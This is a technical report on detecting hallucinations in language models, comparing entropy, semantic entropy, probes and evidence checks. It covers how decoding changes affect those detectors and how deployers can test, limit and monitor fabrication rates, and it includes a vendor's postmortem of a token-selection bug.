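Token entropy detects hallucinations much better in short answers than in long ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Its AUROC was 0.84 on short TriviaQA answers and 0.71 on the names, dates and citations in long answers to LongFact prompts.

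High entropy does not always indicate a hallucination, because entropy also rises when the model is choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. The signal also fades quickly. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Snel and Oh, in which entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC of nearly 0.8 but did little better than chance on the tokens after it. Chakrabarti likewise found that entropy rose at the first unsupported claim and then lost half of that rise within one token. Once a model has written the first half of an invented name, the second half may be easy to predict. A detector should therefore use the highest score within a name or date, not the average.

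### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing what several answers mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. The model answers the same question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
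3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the ten answers in the group. Suppose a model says seven times that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, twice that it opened in 1930 and once that it opened in 1923. Then

SE = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

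The score would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and zero if they all agreed. It would still be 0.80 if the seven matching answers were wrong, because it measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are correct. A wrong answer that the model repeats ten times scores zero, as does a correct one, so no threshold can separate the two.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such consistent errors. These errors seem to be common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. The highest figure may be too high because the paper grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which could put "$3.7 billion" and "$4.1 billion" together. A check for mutual implication should separate them.

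The reported accuracy of semantic entropy varies a lot. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on seven datasets. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the model's logits for cases where all the samples agree. It reached 0.62 to 0.67 on those cases with Qwen3 8B, which is better than semantic entropy's 0.5 but still weak.

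The method needs only the generated text, so it works with any hosted model. But it requires about ten extra answers per question, plus the comparisons. Long answers take more computation, because the software has to split them into claims, write questions about each claim and sample new answers to every question. Semantic entropy is also less likely to flag errors that snowball from earlier ones. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first claims.

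### Probes for long answers

Probes can find traces of a correct answer in intermediate layers, and developers can also train them to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. This requires access to the internal vectors and a set of labelled answers. Running the trained probe adds very little computation.

Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from each token's vector at 95% of the model's depth. On LongFact, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but adapters also change what the model writes unless the training penalises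 this.

The better probe caught only 72% of the fabricated items at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also made the model stop and abstain whenever a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues do not yet consider the probes reliable enough for production.

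A detector can work before the model finishes its answer. In *DRIFT* (2026), on questions that require several steps of reasoning, a detector that read the first 5% of the answer's tokens had an AUROC just 4.9 points lower than one that read them all. For long chains of reasoning, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep a running score for the whole chain so far instead of judging each step separately.

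The best layer for a probe varies by model and dataset. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) choose the layer using the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is roughly the smallest number of values needed to describe how the vectors vary. The dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output. Their rule, FEPoID, picks the first peak, ignoring early bumps where the dimension is still climbing. With this rule, AUROC averaged 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct across five question sets.

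Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss did almost as well as FEPoID on those questions, scoring within 0.01 of it for both models, but took about 30 seconds instead of 10. FEPoID had a clearer advantage on summaries, where it scored 0.77 with Mistral and the lowest-loss probe scored 0.71.

The probe's results also depend on where in the answer it reads the vector. Wang, Cao and colleagues got better results by reading it at the end of the first sentence, before the model starts to ramble. For example, when asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, Llama answered no, then wrote that both were American, and finally changed its answer to yes.

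### Why benchmark scores for probes can mislead

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an average AUROC of 0.952 for a plain logistic regression probe, which matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. But they tested the probe on right and wrong answers written in advance, and the wording of such answers can reveal which are right. On HaluEval, a benchmark of this type, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, got 0.98 from a simple comparison of the answers' words, without using the model. Lee, Seo and Lim ruled out answer length as the explanation for their result, but not other differences in wording.

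Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detectors on answers that they describe as freely generated. On HaluBench, two trained probes reached 0.91, while the methods that need no labels scored close to chance. On RAGTruth, where the answers should follow supplied documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The RAGTruth test set had only about 100 answers, so the test could have missed a modest signal. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that a probe trained to catch false recall will also catch unsupported content.

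### Checking documents or search results

Checking an answer against outside evidence requires a trustworthy source but no access to the model. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the retrieved figure is 5.00%. The check flags the mismatch however confident the model is, so it can catch the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. It fails if the search returns the wrong page or an outdated one.

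It is also the slowest option because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, one sentence can contain tens of claims. It is not perfectly accurate either. When they planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of several candidate tokens | Almost none | AUROC 0.84 on short answers, 0.71 on long ones (Llama 3.3 70B) |
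| Semantic entropy | Generated text | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | AUROC 0.79 in 2024; 0.48–0.62 for GPT-5.4 |
| Probe | Internal vectors and labelled examples | Almost none after training | AUROC 0.87–0.90 on long answers; near chance on RAGTruth |
| Outside evidence | Documents or a search engine | Several searches and model calls per claim | 80.6% of planted errors caught, 15.8% false alarms |

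### How a decoding change can break a detector

Contrastive methods change the probabilities that an entropy detector uses. In the earlier example about the capital of Washington State, DoLa raised the probability of Olympia from 40% to 65%. A detector that flags any chosen token with a probability below 50% would have flagged Olympia without DoLa but not with it, even though the model had gained no new information.

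Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine decoding methods that involve no random sampling. They measured how well uncertainty ranks answers by quality, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. The table shows results on TriviaQA when the uncertainty score is the average token entropy, with that average in brackets:

| Decoding | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
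|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.1 (0.13) | 20.3 (0.80) | 53.8 (0.44) |
| Contrastive search | 52.0 (0.13) | 19.2 (0.75) | 54.3 (0.44) |
| DoLa | 49.2 (0.05) | 18.4 (0.41) | 52.0 (0.26) |
| Contrastive decoding | 25.0 (0.25) | 22.3 (0.85) | not tested |

DoLa cut average entropy by 41% to 62% but changed the quality of the detector's ranking by less than two points. The detector could therefore still rank answers usefully, but a threshold chosen under greedy decoding would miss many errors it previously caught. Contrastive decoding halved the ranking quality in Llama 2.

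Hashimoto and colleagues recommend contrastive search, which discourages repetition and, despite its name, doesn't subtract a weaker model's predictions. Averaged over all their tasks, it beat greedy decoding by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. They also found that SLED ranked answers very badly, but that result is doubtful because their average uncertainty score for SLED on TriviaQA is about −1,721. A negative log-probability can't be below zero, so the software probably left out the softmax.

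A simple precaution is to calculate the entropy from the model's original logits, before the decoder changes them. Semantic entropy similarly needs its own sampling settings, because ten samples generated with greedy decoding are normally identical, which gives every question an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by generating the main answer at a temperature of 0.1 and the ten samples at 1. If a contrastive decoder writes the main answer, the software should also check that this answer matches the largest group of samples. Without that check, the user could see the answer Olympia with an entropy of zero, even though all ten samples were Seattle.

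More varied samples improve detection on some datasets and worsen it on others. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 with classifiers that combine semantic and token signals. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range. AmbigQA's questions have several valid answers (for example, the size of a jury depends on the jurisdiction), so disagreement among samples is often not a sign of error. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

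Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, got a more consistent result with a probe based on how much attention each token receives. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC rose with the temperature, and so did the AUROC of the two methods they compared it with. But they trained new probes at each temperature, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an operator changes the temperature and keeps the old probe. A higher AUROC also doesn't mean fewer undetected errors. If a high temperature adds errors that are easy to detect, the AUROC rises even if the model still makes all its old errors.

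Early exit can deprive a probe of its input. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and Obeso and colleagues' probe reads layer 76. If a token exits at layer 40, the probe gets either no input or a vector copied from an earlier layer, which it wasn't trained on. A probe placed before the exit would still get its input but might be less accurate. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 for a probe at 20% of the model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Self-speculative decoding avoids the problem because it runs the full model to check the drafted tokens.

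DoLa and temperature changes leave all the layers in place, so a probe still has its input, although the text it scores will be different. Probes may still work on this text, because when Obeso and colleagues tested them on text written by other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let m be the cost of missing an unsupported statement, f the cost of a false alarm, and q the probability that the statement is unsupported. If an alarm prevents the harm, raising one is worthwhile when q × m is greater than (1 − q) × f, which means

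q > f / (f + m)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag any answer with more than a 9% chance of being unsupported. This rule works only if the estimated probability is calibrated, and a detector's raw score usually isn't. A deployer can instead try several thresholds on labelled answers from the intended use and add up the harm from misses and false alarms at each one.

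Suppose a model writes 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 50 are fabricated. The middle setting below uses the detection rates of Obeso and colleagues' better probe, and the other settings are invented. Each false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Setting | Fabrications caught | False-alarm rate | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, m = 2 | Total cost, m = 10 | Total cost, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
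| No detector | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 79 | 319 | 1,519 |
| Middle | 72% | 10% | 14 | 95 | 123 | 235 | 795 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 30% | 5 | 285 | 295 | 335 | 535 |

Each setting except "no detector" is the best choice at one of the three weightings of misses against false alarms. When a miss is weighted only twice as heavily as a false alarm, the middle setting is worse than having no detector.

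The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate of fabrication as well as on the detector. At the middle setting, 36 of the 131 alarms are correct, or 27%. If 300 of the 1,000 items were fabricated, the same detector would raise 216 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 76% would be correct. A decoding change that reduces hallucination therefore makes each remaining alarm less likely to be correct, even if the detector works as well as before.

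False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine items and its mistakes are independent, an answer containing 20 genuine names and dates has only a 12% chance of raising no alarm. To limit false alarms to 10% of such answers, the rate per item would have to be about 0.5%.

False alarms do less harm if the software responds to a flag by searching for evidence instead of abstaining. In the example with 50 fabrications, it would search on 131 flagged items instead of all 1,000. If the search were as accurate as Obeso and colleagues found their labelling system to be, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 29 fabrications and 15 genuine items would remain flagged. Two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct, but the system would catch only 58% of the fabrications. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the probe learned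 from that labelling system's labels and may have learned its mistakes too.

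## What deployers should test, limit and monitor

An organisation can change a model's decoding only if it controls the software that runs the model. Customers of the leading hosted models have lost most of their control over sampling settings, so they have to reduce false statements mainly by other means. An organisation that runs an open model can change any part of the decoding, but it has to measure for itself whether a change adds false statements.

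### What a deployer can change

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises customers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k because some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that, on Amazon's cloud service, the previous version requires temperature to be 1 or unset, top-p to be 0.99 or unset, and top-k to be unset. These limits rule out greedy decoding there. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, still accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both.

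Google (2026) deprecated the same three settings on July 21. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and later generations will return an error, according to Vincent Schmalbach's 2026 blog post about the company's migration guide. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had already warned that a temperature below 1 could cause loops or worse performance, which fits the loops Roig saw at temperature zero.

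On OpenAI's models, customers' control over sampling depends on the reasoning effort. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its effort is "none". According to the reseller EvoLink, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that effort level, so customers probably can't set a temperature on them. Some developers of open models also restrict sampling on their own hosted versions. For example, Moonshot AI fixes both temperature and top-p on its Kimi K2.6 service.

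An error message at least makes the restriction obvious. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service, which passes requests on to many models, ignores the three settings for Claude Sonnet 5, and the request still succeeds. A company could therefore record a temperature of zero for every answer even though the model never used it.

The model can also change. On October 8, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested 3.5 Flash at a low temperature could have ended up with a different model and no control over temperature, without changing its code.

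Customers can usually still set the reasoning effort, which affects how often a model guesses. According to Anthropic, the default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2. Deployers should therefore set the effort explicitly and repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

With open models, deployers are limited by what their software supports. Hugging Face's Transformers library added DoLa as a built-in option in 2024, but in 2025 its maintainers moved the code to a separate repository that users must explicitly trust. The library has also offered self-speculative decoding, which differs from unchecked early exit because the full model checks the tokens drafted by early layers. vLLM, the serving software that Roig used, lets operators add code that edits the final logits, which is enough for a repetition penalty or a plausibility constraint. DoLa and early exit need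 access to the intermediate layers, so supporting them requires changing the code that runs the model.

### Taking early exit from proposal to release

Suppose a company runs an open model that answers employees' questions about supplier contracts and reads about 128,000 tokens of documents for each question. An engineer proposes using early exit to make the model faster.

The company should first try checked drafting, which preserves the full model's hallucination rate. Kaplan's arithmetic tests suggest that skipping the check can lose many correct answers for a modest gain in speed. That gain may shrink on a busy server. The hardware reads each layer's weights once for a whole batch of requests, so skipping a layer for one request saves little time if the others still need it. Early exit is worth testing for errors only if it is clearly faster under the company's real load.

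A deployer comparing two decoding settings needs to keep the weights, prompts, documents, hardware and serving software the same for both. Roig found that at 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 14.4% of the relevant questions on one hardware platform and 6.4% on another, both at temperature zero. Roig suspects the serving software caused the difference, because one platform ran a version of vLLM about two months older.

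Fabrication rates can differ even between nominally identical servers. Qwen3 235B had a rate of 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware, which Roig attributes to noise between runs. That gap is larger than many of the effects a deployer would want to detect, so deployers should compare two copies of the old version with each other before comparing the old version with the new one. If the two copies differ by 2 points, a 2-point difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a real change.

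**Choosing the questions.** The test set needs questions about suppliers and clauses that do not appear in the contracts, asked with the full 128,000 tokens in context. Questions that the contracts do answer can miss large differences in how often models make up answers. In Roig's tests at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of questions about facts in a single document correctly. But when the answer was not in the documents, Llama made one up 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%.

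The company can build its test documents from invented facts, as Roig did, so that software can score the answers without a judge. It also needs answerable questions, so that a version that always abstains doesn't pass.

**Setting a limit.** The company should decide how many added errors it will accept before it sees any results. Suppose the current fabrication rate is 5% and the company wants to detect a rise to 7%. With 500 unanswerable questions a day, that would mean ten more made-up answers a day. If each version gets different questions, the number of questions needed per version is approximately

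n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07. Setting a = 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting b = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,210 questions for each version.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number, depending on how often exactly one of them makes up an answer:

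| Design | Questions for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 2,210 each | 2,960 each |
| Same questions, results differ on 8% | 1,570 | 2,100 |
| Same questions, results differ on 4% | 780 | 1,050 |

These figures hold only if the questions are independent. If the company asks ten questions about each set of contracts, and errors within a set have a correlation of 0.05, it needs 45% more questions.

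The company should approve the release only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in made-up answers is below its limit. Suppose it asks both versions 1,000 unanswerable questions. Both make up an answer to 34, only the old version does so for 16, and only the new one for 28. The rates are 5.0% for the old version and 6.2% for the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is not enough to approve the release, because the interval runs from about −0.1 to +2.5 points and the increase could therefore exceed a limit of 2 points. The company should ask more questions or reject the change.

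Deployers need a separate limit on endless repetition, since early exit can make text degenerate. GLM 4.7 looped in only 0.29% of its answers at 128,000 tokens and temperature zero, but Roig calculates that this rate would produce about 640 failed answers a month for 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day.

If the new version passes, the company can send it copies of real requests while showing users only the old version's answers. Employees who know the contracts can then compare a sample of the answers without being told which version wrote each one. This may reveal kinds of questions that the test set left out.

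The company can then release the new version to a small share of users, say 5%. Each conversation should stay with one version, because an early false statement can affect later answers. The company can't quickly measure the fabrication rate from ordinary traffic, because it doesn't know the right answers to most users' questions, but it can add test questions with known answers to both live systems. At 200 a day, the same-question designs in the table would take about four to eight days to reach an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

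For each answer, the company should log the model and software versions, the prompt version, the documents supplied, the exit threshold and the share of tokens that exited early. For hosted models, it should also log which model actually answered and any settings the provider ignored. Without these records, the company can't tell whether a cluster of complaints began with the decoding change. The records may contain confidential questions, so the company also has to decide who can read them and for how long.

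Before releasing a decoding change, the company should write down the conditions for restoring the old version and keep that version ready to run. One condition is a fabrication rate above the limit. Another could be a single false statement that causes serious harm. Daily tests need a stricter threshold than a single test because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If each day's questions are independent and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days is 51%.

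### The token-selection fault at Anthropic

Even a careful release can miss a fault in decoding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. One of them affected how the software chose tokens:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround.
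2. They later traced the problem to numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token ranked first, and that token could disappear.
3. In late August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

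Such a fault can produce a false answer even when the model ranks the right one first. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to Canberra and 8% to Sydney, and the software drops Canberra, greedy decoding will output Sydney. Anthropic does not report how many false statements the bug caused.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

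Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance tests, spot checks and small trial releases. The evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer would show little change. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls made it harder to examine the affected conversations, and the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms.

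An average can also hide the effects of the other two bugs. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse results than others. The other bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

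Anthropic has since replaced the approximate operation with an exact one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and committed to running quality tests continuously on live systems. A deployer could go further and test token selection separately from the model. The test would feed saved logits into the token-selection software at every batch size in use, then check that greedy decoding returns the top token and that random draws match the intended probabilities. This would expose a dropped token before it changed a benchmark score.

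Bug fixes need testing too. Anthropic notes that the corrected operation may slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, and that some users may benefit from adjusting top-p.

### Safeguards that do not depend on decoding

Most protection against false statements is available whether or not the deployer controls decoding, but the evidence for it has gaps.

Checking sources seems to have the largest effect. In HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, although it didn't help in every subject. Searching before answering doesn't ensure that the cited page supports the claim, so a separate check afterwards is still useful, and it can be inexpensive. When Fan and colleagues had their judge check about 120 claims from ten responses, the searches cost about $0.11. The total cost, including the judge model, was about a third of that of an OpenAI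 model with its own web search.

Permitting a model to abstain requires even less, only a sentence in the prompt. In the clinical tests by Omar and colleagues, a cautionary prompt cut hallucination by a third. But models often fail to follow such instructions, as happened in the tests of factorized contrastive decoding when the passage didn't contain the answer.

Explicit rules about what the model may change can also help. Indukuri and Agrawal tested several safeguards in their résumé experiment, including prompt rules, a list of technology release dates, automatic checks and a second model as reviewer. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-nano made 62 detected errors in 25 résumés without safeguards, none with the prompt rules alone and three with all the safeguards. Two of those three were probably false alarms, such as a flagged change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst".

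The result for the prompt rules is promising but not conclusive, because finding no errors in 25 résumés is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of résumés. Of the 62 errors, 55 were cloud services that the candidate had not used. The full set of safeguards includes an automatic check that removes these errors, but it uses the same code as the detector that counts them, so their count is zero by design when the check is on.

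The counts of technologies that did not exist at the time of the job are more informative, because they come from a different detector. With all the safeguards on, these errors fell from 20 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, but only from 8 to 4 for GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 1.

Supplying better data may also help. Freeman and colleagues gave GPT-5 a structured registry of equipment data and compared its answers with those from an ordinary prompt. A judge model preferred the answer with the registry in all 100 trials. However, the trials repeated one task, and the judge was also GPT-5. It did not check whether the answers were true, so the result does not show that the registry reduced errors.

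Their other tests show that a sensible-sounding safeguard can make answers worse. Splitting a complex request into a fact-extraction step and a writing step produced a better answer in only 34 of 100 trials. A revised version did better in eight of ten trials.

Human review is the most flexible safeguard but also the slowest. The two postgraduates who checked HalluHard's judge needed about an hour per response. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 answers a day would take about 125 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers can also disagree, as those two sometimes did.

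Reviewers also need an independent source to check the model's output against. Freeman and colleagues point out that hallucinations tend to follow the conventions of a field, so they look credible to a reviewer who has no such source. For example, a lawyer who reads a summary of a contract without the contract itself may approve a mistake because it is fluently written.

It makes sense to reserve full review for answers where an error could do serious harm, such as a drug dose or a court filing, and to give the reviewer the source. For other uses, reviewers can check the answers a detector flags, plus a random sample to estimate how many errors it misses.

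### What official texts ask for

The main official guidance on hallucination in the United States is the voluntary Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. NIST calls the problem "confabulation." It suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during later monitoring. It also advises against drawing broad conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile sets no maximum error rate and has no specific rules for decoding.

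The accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about supplier contracts would normally fall outside this category.

Providers, meaning the organisations that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their own name, must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. They must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, and monitor the system after its release. Deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets no numerical limit for false statements.

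These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

When they do apply, a deployer that changes decoding could take on the provider's duties, because these pass to any organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Unchecked early exit might count as such a modification if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and the added errors affected the system's compliance. A deployer planning this change should therefore settle the question with the provider before release.
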